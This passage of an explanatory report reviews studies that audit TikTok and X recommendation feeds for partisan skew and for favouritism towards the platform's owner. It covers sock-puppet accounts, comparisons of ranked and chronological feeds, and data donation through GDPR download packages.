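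Most of the opposing material attacked the account's own party. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican ones at a rate of 5.8%. The chi-squared statistic for this gap is 234, well above the 3.84 needed for significance. The test seems to treat every video as independent, but correcting for that with a design effect as large as 10.95 would still leave the statistic at about 21. The gap in videos that praise the other side (2.9% against 2.3%) is much less certain. Its statistic is 4.94, so a design effect of 1.3 would make it insignificant.

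#### Could engagement explain it?

TikTok would produce a skew without any favouritism if Republican videos were simply more popular. To test this, the team built 48 models (39 according to the methods section) of a feed driven by engagement alone. Each model drew a random sample from the videos that the accounts had seen up to a given week. Some models gave videos with more likes a higher chance of selection. Others used shares, comments, plays, followers or combinations of these, and some favoured recent videos. The real skew was larger than in any of the models, many of which leaned Democratic.

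This is a good test of crude popularity. It is even biased in TikTok's favour, because the models drew from videos that TikTok had already chosen to show, so any favouritism in that choice would have carried over into the predictions. But likes depend partly on past recommendations, the same problem that sales rank caused on Amazon. The team tried to correct for this by dividing each video's likes by an estimate of how often TikTok had recommended it (plays minus shares). That estimate is rough, since one shared link can bring in many viewers.

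A bigger gap is that the models used one popularity score for everyone, while real recommender systems predict what a particular kind of user will watch. Democrats may keep watching videos that infuriate them while Republicans scroll past, which would lead the system to show Democrats more attacks. The team looked for this pattern in the comments and found no sign of it. Republicans made up a slightly larger share of commenters on Democratic videos than Democrats did on Republican videos, though the difference could be chance. But comments are a poor substitute for watch time, which only TikTok has data on.

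The team also calculated that, to explain the skew, a hidden difference in engagement would have to be 9.4 times the largest Republican advantage in any metric they could see. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) had put the figure at 98 times the gap in likes in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*. Such a large change from using a different comparison suggests that neither number should carry much weight. Nobody knows how much watch times differ between the parties, so it is unclear whether 9.4 times is implausible.

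The training may be the weakest point. Eight of the 12 Democratic training channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators. Independent creators probably resemble the rest of TikTok more than senators do, so their viewers may be easier to classify. Republican accounts would then get a more partisan feed because TikTok had classified them more accurately. Training moved the Republican accounts further from the neutral accounts than it moved the Democratic ones, which fits both this explanation and favouritism equally well. Training both groups only on independent creators would help to separate the two explanations.

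#### From the skew to the owner

Even if the skew is real and engagement does not explain it, it has no obvious link to the interests of ByteDance, TikTok's owner at the time. ByteDance might have wanted Donald Trump to win, since Congress passed a bipartisan bill in April 2024 to force a sale or a ban, and Trump opposed a ban during the campaign. But Trump had tried to ban the app in 2020, so a Democratic skew would have been just as easy to explain. A theory of owner bias would be more convincing if it predicted something that popularity does not, such as a jump in the skew when Trump changed position. The audit began only at the end of April 2024, and the skew stayed fairly level from then on.

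The same team found a left-leaning skew in YouTube's American recommendations in 2023, as they note in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*. Large ranked feeds probably often lean one way or the other, for reasons that include who posts there and who watches. A lean is therefore weak evidence of an owner's bias unless it matches an interest specified in advance. Otherwise, anyone who inferred ByteDance's politics from the TikTok result would also have to infer from the YouTube result that Google favours Democrats. Researchers have also used test accounts to study subjects such as Tibet and Tiananmen, which would more naturally interest a Chinese owner than American party politics.

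The team's language has become more careful. Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in PsyPost's *TikTok’s algorithm exhibited pro-Republican bias during 2024 presidential race, study finds* that the algorithm "was not neutral" and that popularity and engagement could not explain the bias. The 2025 version of the paper also used the word "bias". The 2026 version mostly uses "skew" and adds that the mechanism cannot be determined from the data. The team now says that the findings do not show that TikTok acted deliberately.

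### Two audits of X

The owner's interest is easier to identify on X because Musk campaigned for Trump in 2024. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 accounts from 2 October to 19 November 2024, in four groups of 30. Left-leaning accounts followed ten news outlets and leading Democrats, right-leaning accounts followed the Republican equivalents, balanced accounts followed a mixture, and neutral accounts followed nobody. Software recorded each account's "For You" feed four times a day, collecting 9.79 million posts in total.

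The neutral group matters most because X had little information about these accounts beyond randomly chosen interests, birth dates and locations. The researchers gave more weight to posts near the top of the feed and ranked authors by exposure. Among the top 20 authors, right-leaning ones received 30.16% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 12.92%. Among the top 100, the shares were 31.39% and 20.83%.

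This shows that newcomers to X saw more of the right than of the left, but not that X favoured the right, because the audit didn't measure how many right-leaning posts there were or how much other users liked them. An audit from before Musk's major changes is another reason for caution. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) analysed 18 accounts around the 2022 midterm elections and found a small rightward shift in the ranked feed compared with the chronological one. Whom each test account followed affected the partisan skew more than the algorithm did.

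One result from Ye and colleagues seems to clear Musk. Of the 50 most recommended authors in left-leaning accounts' feeds, he was the most "de-amplified". Their measure compares an author's exposure E, in weighted appearances per 1,000 posts, with the exposure in balanced accounts:

change = ((E in left-leaning accounts + 1) / (E in balanced accounts + 1) − 1) × 100%

A boost that applied to everyone would not show up as a boost in this comparison. Suppose Musk's exposure would naturally be 1.5 in left-leaning accounts and 3 in balanced ones, a change of −37.5%. If X multiplied both by ten, to 15 and 30, the change would be −48%. Musk would look more suppressed even though left-leaning accounts saw ten times as much of him. The result therefore shows that X personalised Musk's reach, but it is not evidence for or against an overall boost.

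#### Accounts that don't behave like people

The accounts in both audits followed others but never liked or replied to anything, which few real users would do for six weeks. Ye and colleagues explain that reactions would start feedback loops and make the groups harder to compare, and that they wanted to measure the system's starting point. Duskin and colleagues add that they did not want to amplify misleading election posts, and that the less active three-quarters of Twitter users post nothing in a typical month. The posting figure is weak support, because people who never post may still like things. Passive accounts give a fair picture of a newcomer's feed but a poor picture of one shaped by years of use, which studies of real users' feeds cover better.

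Morosini and colleagues tried to make the accounts more lifelike without losing control of them. They wrote 14 personas from American census and survey data, each with an age, a home, an education and a political type, and had the language model GPT-4o act as each one. For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each persona had 80 accounts, and all 1,120 ran on X from 5 to 28 November 2024.

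The design separates what users do from what the platform can see about them. In most audits the "young" and "old" accounts also behave differently, so nobody can tell which difference the platform responded to. Here, 20 accounts per persona kept the original profile, while three further groups of 20 each changed one trait: location, age or gender. The persona's instructions stayed the same, so the 25-year-old and the 70-year-old would react identically to the same post. The researchers define the platform's response to the trait as

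Δ = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Y is the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, and E is its average. S is the visible trait, set to s₁ in one group and s₀ in the other, and π is the fixed rule for behaviour. If toxic posts make up 5% of the feed for a persona's accounts with the older birth date and 4% for those with the younger one, Δ is one percentage point. The two groups' histories may diverge as their feeds do, but that divergence starts with the platform's response, so it belongs in the measurement.

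Averaged over all personas, the traits hardly mattered. Two of 18 effects were significant at the usual 5% level, and neither remained so after correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, when chance alone would produce about 13, and joint tests confirmed that some of the differences were real. The researchers sensibly treat these results as exploratory, because each group had only 20 accounts. A null result may mean that X ignores a trait such as gender, or that it never guessed the user's gender from the display name. The method could still test whether an owner shows different posts to people in swing states, because a researcher can change an account's location while keeping its behaviour fixed.

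The same accounts also read the chronological "Following" feed. Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of that feed and about 18.4% of "For You", a relative increase of 23.3%. The share of left-leaning posts showed no clear change. Personalisation does not easily explain this, because right-leaning posts gained about as much among left-leaning personas (22.3%) as among right-leaning ones (24.5%). A general preference for the right would explain it, but so would a surge of popular right-leaning posts in the three weeks after Trump won. The comparison also does not separate the effect of ranking from that of the larger pool of posts behind "For You".

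GPT-4o may not react as a real conservative or progressive would. Morosini and colleagues answer that any consistent difference cancels out when they compare two groups with the same persona. That works for Δ but less well for the comparison of feeds, as they acknowledge, because the model's habits influence what "For You" shows. The instructions also encouraged the model to react to at least one post in five, which is more than many people do.

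### Musk's posts in twelve new accounts

A much smaller test by the magazine Fortune measured the owner's own reach, which none of these audits set out to do. *Elon Musk’s tweets about politics appear in X users’ feeds* (Hays, 2024) describes how the magazine created 12 accounts with interests such as fashion, finance and sport, and scrolled through "For You" for five minutes a day on each, over five days in late October 2024. None of the accounts followed Musk or engaged with his posts. He appeared in about 90% of the sessions, and in two-thirds of them one of his posts was among the first three. His posts did not appear on eight of the accounts on the first day, but they had appeared on all 12 by the end of the second session.

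Twelve accounts are enough to estimate how common this was. If only 78% of new accounts set up in the same way saw Musk's posts that quickly, the chance that all 12 would do so is about 5% (0.78¹²), so the true share was probably higher. A larger sample would have added little. The strength of the finding comes from the number of accounts rather than the 4,500 or so posts that Fortune logged, because those posts all came from the same 12 feeds.

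The test lacks a comparison group. Musk had about 203 million followers, more than anyone else on X, and could post 20 or more times a day about an election that was a week or two away. Even a system that gave him no special treatment might well show his posts to strangers. Two former Twitter employees told Hays that popularity could not explain why the test accounts saw so many posts from one person, and one thought a "manual override" almost certain. Their experience gives their view some weight, and the engineers' account of the Super Bowl multiplier makes an override believable. But Hays does not report that either former employee had seen the code then in use. X did not respond to requests for comment.

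In the oddest result, one account saw more than twice as many of Elon Musk's posts after it clicked "not interested in Elon Musk". The increase might have happened without the click, because nearly all the accounts were seeing more of Musk each day. Comparing it with a twin account that never clicked would have helped test this with almost no extra work. Ten pairs of twins would have been better, since one pair could differ by chance.

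A version of the test for bias toward the owner would count how often posts by Musk appear, and how often posts by perhaps 30 other heavily followed accounts do. The other accounts would all post often about politics, and several would share his views. Nobody on X matches Musk exactly, so the researchers would first use the other 30 to estimate how often an account is shown to strangers, given its followers, posting rate and likes. They would then check whether Musk appears far more often than that estimate predicts. If he doesn't, bias would still be possible, since past boosts may have earned him some of his likes. If he does in the feeds of a hundred new accounts, and outspoken allies with similar audiences don't, neither his politics nor his popularity would explain this well.

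## Comparing ranked and chronological feeds of the same people

A researcher can study feeds shaped by years of use by recording a real person's ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment. Both come from the same person, at the same time, with the same followed accounts, so none of these can explain a difference between the feeds.

### Recording both feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023. Each participant installed a Chrome extension that copied the first ten posts of their ranked feed while an overlay kept them from reacting to the posts. At the same time, the researchers' software requested the ten newest posts from the accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the posts from both feeds in shuffled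 order. They could take part once in each of four waves, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds. On average, 2.35 of the ten posts appeared in both feeds.

About 77% of the participants leaned left, and 18% of those who agreed to take part never completed the data collection, either because the extension failed or because they chose not to use it. This unrepresentative sample limits how far the results apply to other users, but it affects the comparison between the two feeds less, because each participant supplied both.

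### Measuring amplification

Amplification is how much more often content appears in the ranked feed than in a stated comparison. With two feeds of equal length, the formula is

amplification = (appearances in ranked feeds / appearances in chronological feeds − 1) × 100%

The measure is 0% when the two feeds have equal numbers of appearances, 100% when the ranked feed has twice as many, and −50% when it has half as many. The last column of this table shows the results for Milli and colleagues' counts.

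| Account | Posts in chronological feeds | Posts in ranked feeds | Difference | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 151 | 1,387 | +1,236 | +819% |
| President Biden (@POTUS) | 206 | 295 | +89 | +43% |
| Jack Posobiec, a right-wing activist | 123 | 171 | +48 | +39% |
| @vidsthatgohard, a video-clip account | 6 | 103 | +97 | +1,617% |
| Reuters | 532 | 14 | −518 | −97% |

Musk's posts took up about 8% of the places in the ranked feeds and less than 1% in the chronological ones. Milli and colleagues compared accounts by how many more posts each had in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones. By that measure, Musk gained far more than the next account, which gained only 144 posts. He stands out less when the gains are calculated as percentages. Percentages exaggerate the gains of accounts that start from almost nothing, while differences in the number of posts exaggerate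 those of accounts that many people already follow.

It is fairer to compare Musk with accounts that were already common. Of the 25 accounts that appeared most often in chronological feeds, only four appeared more often in ranked ones, and the largest rise after Musk's was Biden's 43%. Even this comparison slightly overstates the evidence for owner bias, because most of the 25 are news organisations and brands that post all day, which helps them much more in a chronological feed than in a ranked one. Posting habits are a much better explanation than suppression for Reuters' 97% fall in ranked feeds, even though Musk has attacked Reuters, because Fox News also fell by 74% and CNN by 67%.

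Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, used a baseline that allows for how much each account posts. They counted everything that a participant's followed accounts published over two weeks, and checked how much of it the participant's feed displayed:

amplification = (share of the account's posts displayed / share of all followed accounts' posts displayed − 1) × 100%

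Suppose Musk publishes 200 posts and a follower's feed shows 40 of them, or 20%. If the feed shows 5% of all posts from the accounts that person follows, Musk's amplification is 300%. It would still be 300% if he posted half as often and the feed still showed 20% of his posts.

In Bouchaud and colleagues' data from 463 French volunteers, accounts that posted more than ten times a day had an amplification of −22%, and accounts with more than 110,000 followers had −10%. Musk had a very large following and posted often, so ordinary ranking might have held his posts back slightly. These figures are averages, though, and few large accounts attract as many reactions as his.

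Neither formula works well for accounts that a person doesn't follow. These accounts supplied about 37% of the posts in the French volunteers' ranked feeds, but their posts reach a chronological feed only when a followed account reposts them. The baseline is therefore close to zero, and almost any appearance looks like enormous amplification. Bouchaud and colleagues left such posts out of their calculation for this reason. Leaving them out is a real loss in Musk's case, because part of the complaint in February 2023 was that people saw his posts without following him. The best substitute is to compare how often non-followers' feeds show his posts and those of other famous accounts that the same people don't follow.

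### Musk and Biden in 376 people's feeds

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the February 2023 feeds. To correct for the surplus of left-leaning participants, it matched each of the 188 right-leaning ones with a left-leaning one of similar age, gender, race, education, income and reason for using Twitter. It then counted how many of these 376 people saw each account at least once.

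Musk reached 94 people in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one, a rise from 25% of participants to 48%. Biden's official account fell from 74 people to 68. More participants followed Musk than any other account, so his first place in both feeds is unsurprising. The growth of his lead over Biden from 20 people to 111 does need explaining.

By this measure, Biden reached 8% fewer people in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones, whereas the count of posts showed a 43% rise. Part of the reason is that Efstratiou and colleagues used longer recordings, in which the chronological feeds held more posts than the ranked ones. The chronological feeds contained 31,900 pairs of a person and an account that the person saw, and the ranked feeds contained 17,700. Accounts therefore had fewer chances to appear in a ranked feed, and Biden's 8% fall was smaller than average. As a share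 of all pairs, his reach grew by a factor of 1.7 and Musk's by 3.4. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording the same number of posts from each feed.

The collection period overlaps with the boost for Musk that Platformer reported. Milli and colleagues note Musk's denial but think their data show abnormally high amplification. The data could support a more specific test, because the first wave began two days before engineers reportedly deployed the boost on 13 February. Musk's popularity might explain a high average over the whole period, but it would not explain a jump that afternoon. Leaving out his replies would help separate the boost from the reply bug that Musk described.

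Participants also said whether they wanted to see posts like each one. Overall, they liked the ranked posts slightly better than the chronological ones, but they liked the ranked feed's political posts less. If they also rejected Musk's posts more often than other posts that ranked equally high, it would be harder to argue that the system was only giving people what they wanted. But people often react to posts they dislike, and the system learns from reactions, so a ranking with no special rule for Musk could also produce this result.

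### Why right-leaning accounts gained

Efstratiou and colleagues also asked which accounts the ranked feed favoured. They classified an account as right-leaning or left-leaning if its followers among the participants came clearly from one side, and called the rest neutral. The ranked feed showed everyone more right-leaning accounts than the lists of accounts they followed would predict. Democrats saw about twice as many, and Republicans saw 13% more.

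The team then fitted a regression to the 2,667 accounts that at least three participants followed. The outcome was the change in how many people saw the account when the feed switched from chronological to ranked. The explanatory variables included political leaning, follower count, verification, the use of links and pictures, and the shares of the account's posts that were political or stirred up conflict. The last variable was whether Musk had replied to the account or reposted it since buying Twitter.

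Once the regression controlled for these factors, right-leaning accounts did no better than neutral ones (p = 0.92). Accounts that stirred up conflict gained reach, and right-leaning accounts did so in 30% of their posts, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. Accounts with the old business or government verification lost reach. Musk's attention had the largest positive effect.

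The researchers conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained because of their behaviour and closeness to Musk, not their politics. Two results give reason to doubt this. With all the controls applied, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones, but left-leaning accounts still did worse than neutral ones (p < 0.001). The regression also showed no gain for paying subscribers, although Twitter's published code boosted them. That boost may have had little effect on how many people saw subscribers. If it did have a substantial effect, the regression failed to detect it and could have failed to detect a political boost too.

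The measure of conflict is also rough. A language model labelled the posts, and its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.7 out of 1 when checked against one researcher's hand labels for 200 of them.

#### Is the owner's attention a control or part of the bias?

Musk had replied to or reposted 17% of the right-leaning accounts, 6% of the neutral ones and 4% of the left-leaning ones. An account he had replied to or reposted reached about 1.5 more of the 376 participants in the ranked feed, all else equal. Holding his attention constant makes sense when testing whether the system has a rule about politics, but it may remove the effect being investigated when the question is whether the system serves its owner, depending on how attention and reach are connected.

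| Possible connection | Is it owner bias? |
|---|---|
| Musk replies to accounts that are already gaining reach | No, so the regression should control for it |
| Musk's audience discovers an account and engages with it | Only to the extent that a boost gave Musk that audience |
| The system favours accounts that Musk interacts with | Yes, if stated policy doesn't disclose it, and a control would hide it |

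The regression can't distinguish between these explanations. It records whether Musk interacted with an account at any point in four months, so some of the replies may have come after the account's reach had grown. A better test would follow accounts before and after Musk's first reply and compare them with accounts that received a first reply from another very popular user. If both groups gained equally, ordinary publicity would be enough to explain the effect.

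Musk's attention was probably not the main reason for the right's gains. Right-leaning accounts were about ten percentage points more likely than neutral ones to receive it. Multiplying that difference by 1.5 people gives roughly 0.16 extra participants per right-leaning account. This is a small gain for the right as a whole, even if Musk's attention made a large difference to the 99 right-leaning accounts that received it.

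### What happens when people switch feeds

People who use the ranked feed may start following accounts it recommends. Those accounts then appear in the chronological feed too, so the baseline reflects some of the ranking system's past influence. To measure that influence, researchers have to change which feed people use.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran such an experiment in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. They paid active American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. YouGov, a polling company, recruited the participants, and 4,965 finished. About 85% said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

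Some participants also installed an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. The researchers used a language model to classify the posts.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
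| From conservative news outlets | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| From liberal news outlets | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

After adjustment for differences between users, the ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones than the chronological feed. But it promoted activists on both sides, and it reduced posts from conservative news outlets by 59% and from liberal ones by 56%. A system built to help conservatives would probably not have reduced posts from their news outlets. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, so a preference for whatever gets reactions explains much of this pattern, though it may not explain all of the advantage for conservative posts.

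#### An effect in one direction

Among participants who had used the chronological feed before the experiment, those who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change. Participants who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable shift in either direction.

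Gauthier and colleagues think the reason is that people keep following the accounts they have found. Participants who switched the ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while those who switched it off didn't unfollow anyone in particular. This could also explain why experiments that switched off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effects. Another possible explanation is that the two groups differed to begin with. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which takes a deliberate choice, and they were older and better educated. The results held after the researchers adjusted for such traits, but the researchers acknowledge they can't rule out differences in personality.

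The experiment provides little evidence about Musk's intentions. It shows that a skewed feed can change opinions, which makes owner bias more worrying if it exists, but an accidental skew would have the same effect. The experiment also took place about a year before Musk endorsed Trump.

#### The baseline moves

The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the ranking on than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. This is the most useful result for anyone who compares feeds, but the estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points) because few participants ran the extension.

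Suppose posts from conservative accounts would make up 15% of someone's chronological feed if X had never ranked anything. Using the ranked feed for a few weeks leads this person to follow new accounts, which raises the share in the chronological feed to 24%. If the share in the ranked feed is now 27%, comparing the two feeds shows a skew of 3 percentage points, although the total effect of ranking is 12.

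The same problem affects the figures for Musk. Some of the 94 people who saw him in the chronological feed may have followed him because Twitter kept recommending him. If so, the rise from 94 to 179 understates his advantage. Comparing the two feeds measures what the ranking adds to the accounts people already follow, but misses its earlier influence on which accounts they followed.

X has since made the chronological baseline harder to find. According to NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X*, Grok now also ranks the "Following" feed, although users can still choose a chronological version. Social Media Today reported that X turned the new ranking on automatically for everyone with the latest version of the app. An extension that opened "Following" without selecting the chronological option would now compare one ranked feed with another and might find little amplification. Researchers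 need to select that option and then check that the posts run from newest to oldest, allowing for reposts, which carry the date of the original.

### The skew before Musk

Twitter's own researchers had a cleaner baseline. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on a chronological home feed and left them there. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this control group, which included nearly two million daily users, with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed. These were different people, but with groups this large, chance differences between them hardly matter. The formula allows for the ranked group being four times as large:

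amplification = ((people reached in the ranked group + 1) / (4 × people reached in the control group + 4) − 1) × 100%

The added 1 and 4 prevent division by zero when nobody in the control group saw the posts. A person counted as reached if at least half of a post stayed on their screen for half a second.

The home feed had never recommended accounts to people in the control group, so ranking had less influence on whom they followed than it did for ordinary users. It still had some influence, because Twitter suggested accounts to follow in other places and people in the control group saw posts that users of the ranked feed had shared. Huszár and colleagues expect that this influence made the measured differences too small.

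"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" covered 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party in six of the countries, and the difference in Germany was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour.

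Individual politicians on the right had no such advantage. Both results can be true because the audiences of party colleagues can overlap. Suppose that two parties have two members each, that every member reaches 100 people in the chronological feed and 150 in the ranked one, and that party colleagues reach the same 100 people in the chronological feed. If the ranked feed shows both left-wing members to the same 150 people, their party's amplification is 50%. If it shows the right-wing members to audiences that have only 50 people in common, they reach 250 people between them and their party's amplification is 150%, although each member's is still 50%. A study of an owner's political allies should therefore report both individual and group amplification, because a system can spread a movement more widely without favouring any one of its members.

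Twitter had no controlling owner in 2020, and Jack Dorsey's managers had no obvious reason to tilt the feed to the right. The skew more likely came from how the ranking system responded to engagement, although Huszár and colleagues did not identify the cause.

Claims about Musk depend on whether the skew grew under him, and the studies described here can't show that because they measured different things. Huszár and colleagues counted people reached by legislators, while Gauthier and colleagues counted conservative posts from anyone, so the Canadian Conservatives' 167% can't be compared directly with the 20% rise in conservative posts. Musk could also have inherited a skew that suited him and decided to leave it alone. It would be hard to call that owner-directed bias as long as the company says it ranks by engagement and does so.

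Users' replies may explain why the ranking treats Democrats and Republicans differently, but the evidence is thin. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the ranked and chronological feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024 and compared the values expressed in the posts with those the users said they held. The ranking tended to promote values that users did not share, especially for Democrats. Democrats also tended to reply to posts that clashed with their values, and the code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. But Epstein and colleagues recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies.

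None of this explains why Musk's posts appeared nine times as often in the ranked feeds of February 2023. The obvious check is to compare that figure with his amplification before he bought the company, measured the same way. Twitter could have calculated the earlier figure from its control group for any day since 2016, because the formula uses only two counts.

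## Collecting platform records from users

Outsiders can't query a platform's archive, but each user can ask for a part of it. In the European Union, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, and they don't have to give a reason. This individual right is separate from the access that the Digital Services Act gives researchers. Platforms usually respond with a download package, a compressed folder of files that list activity such as what the user watched, liked and searched for. Users can give these records, or captures of their feeds, to researchers, a practice called data donation.

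### From the request to the upload

Hase, Ausloos and colleagues (2024), in *Fulfilling data access obligations*, pooled the experience of 12 donation projects. The procedure usually has four steps.

1. The user requests the package in the platform's settings and, on most platforms, chooses a file format. Researchers want one that software can read easily, and users who pick the version meant for human readers create extra work.
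2. The platform prepares the package. The law allows a month, but large platforms often need only minutes or days. In May 2024 the packages from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube expired four to seven days after they became available, so a donor who missed the notification had to start again.
3. The user opens the package in a donation tool such as Port, which runs on the user's own device. The tool extracts the records that the study needs and removes names and other private details before anything leaves the device.
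4. The tool shows the user what remains. The user can delete entries, then agrees to the upload or cancels it.

Standing panels, by contrast, record feeds as people use them. The Markup's Citizen Browser captured what Facebook showed a paid panel of Americans. From this data, The Markup (2021) reported that Facebook kept recommending political groups after telling Congress it would stop. This was a direct test of stated policy, and it required a panel to be in place when Facebook made the promise. Mozilla's RegretsReporter, a browser extension from 2020, asked YouTube users to report videos they wished they had not watched. Those reports could identify bad recommendations but not show how common they were, because people had no reason to report good ones.

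A browser extension can record everything on the screen in order, including posts the user ignored. The extensions that captured two feeds at once did this. But an extension records nothing from before it was installed, and it usually misses the phone app. A download package covers phone use and includes data from before anyone suspected bias, but the company decides what goes into it.

### What the packages leave out

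To test for owner bias, researchers need to know what a post was, who published it, when and why it appeared, and whether the user watched it. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (Karnam, Bechtold and colleagues, 2025) compared the data packages of three platforms. The table combines its findings on viewing records with Hase and colleagues' observation that information on recommendations is missing.

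| Information | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | About six months | Two weeks at most | Life of the account |
| Link to the post | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who published it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time of viewing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether it was an advertisement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the system recommended it | No | No | No |
| How long the user watched | No | No | No |

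The most serious gap is the missing information on recommendations. If a package lists 40 of the owner's videos, the system may have recommended them, or the donor may have visited the owner's profile. The donor's search history and list of followed accounts help a little, since someone who neither followed nor searched for the owner probably got most of the videos through recommendations.

Packages also omit posts that the platform offered but the user skipped. Platforms don't explain when they count a video as seen, which could be as soon as it appears or only after some seconds. So if the owner's videos make up a smaller share of someone's viewing history than before, the system may have shown fewer of them or the user may have skipped more.

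On TikTok, researchers have to look up every link to learn who published the video, and they can't do that for deleted videos. Losing the deleted videos matters little in a study of the owner's own posts, which the owner has no reason to delete, but it is a serious problem if researchers suspect that the platform removes a certain kind of post.

### How accurate the records are

Karnam and colleagues checked the packages against their own logs. From October to December 2024 they ran automated accounts that watched 20 to 25 short videos per session, for nearly 30 sessions on each platform, while the browser recorded all its traffic with the platform. They then requested the packages and scored the agreement between the two records:

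agreement = entries in both records / entries in either record

If the log and the package each list 100 videos and share 95 of them, the score is 95 / 105, or about 90%. TikTok's packages scored 100% and YouTube's 99.5%. Instagram's scored 91% for its home feed, mostly because accounts had changed their names or disappeared and because timestamps could be off by up to a minute. But the Instagram packages did not list any videos watched in Reels, the platform's feed of short videos, so researchers can't use them to study owner bias there. The score does not reflect this omission.

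TikTok's perfect score is encouraging, but the team used only three automated accounts across all the platforms. Those accounts also watched every video for at least 15 seconds, so the team could not tell whether TikTok also records videos that users swipe away after one second.

Records can also disappear later. On YouTube, about 12% of the entries in one data package were missing from another requested about two months later. Most of the missing entries were advertisements, and the rest were videos that were no longer on the site.

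The period covered also varies by person. Among 33 people who donated packages from all three platforms, some TikTok histories went back about 180 days and others about 450, even though the comparison included only people with older accounts. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, a German panel study published in 2026, reports a usual period of three months for TikTok and seven days for Instagram. Anyone who plans to compare feeds before and after an event should collect the packages quickly and more than once.

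#### What donors delete

The German panel study also measured what researchers lose when donors are allowed to remove records. It asked 2,318 social media users for packages from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram in late summer 2024 and invited them again in early 2025. Donors received €5 for the first package and €3 for each additional one.

In the first round 297 people donated, and 40 of them deleted something. Nobody deleted any of their TikTok viewing history, perhaps because it consists of bare links and times that reveal nothing at a glance. Those 40 preferred to delete comments, searches and the names of accounts they followed. On average they deleted 43% of the affected records on TikTok and 80% on Facebook. They were younger than the other donors but had similar politics.

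The record of what people watched survives, but researchers need the deleted searches and follow lists to judge whether a donor sought out the owner's posts. The study should therefore ask donors whether they follow the owner, which takes one survey question.

Refusal causes much more data loss than deletion. About 87% of the participants donated nothing, and only 49 of the 845 TikTok users donated their TikTok package. Two-thirds of the first-round donors did not donate again. Facebook also changed the structure of its packages during the second round, which made an unknown number of donations unreadable.

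### The feeds of 681 German TikTok users

A project on the German federal election of February 2025 recruited data donors through the media instead of a survey panel. The broadcaster BR, two Stuttgart newspapers, the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin and the University of Zurich asked TikTok users for their viewing histories and voting preferences. In return, donors got an analysis of their own feeds. According to the Stuttgarter Zeitung, 681 people took part. In *TikTok Users' Encounters with Political Content during the 2025 German Federal Election*, Bruns (2025) reports on a talk by the project's leader, Lion Wedel. According to the talk, the researchers received 981 donations, but only 688 contained a viewing history, apparently because TikTok changed its data packages midway.

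The team calculated the percentage of political videos among those each donor had viewed since 1 January, then averaged the percentages so that a few heavy TikTok users would not dominate the result. In the average feed, only 3.7% of videos had a political hashtag, and 1.2% came from parties or politicians. In the later analysis, which used a broader definition and 2.8 million videos, the political share was about 5%.

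Donors mostly saw videos from the party they supported and parties close to it politically. Voters for the Left Party, the Greens and the Social Democrats saw many videos from those three parties but few from the conservative CDU or the far-right AfD. The AfD was much more prominent in videos that mentioned a party than in videos from official party accounts. Because the sample leaned so far to the left, many of the videos that mentioned the AfD may well have attacked it, so counting mentions would be a poor way to look for favouritism.

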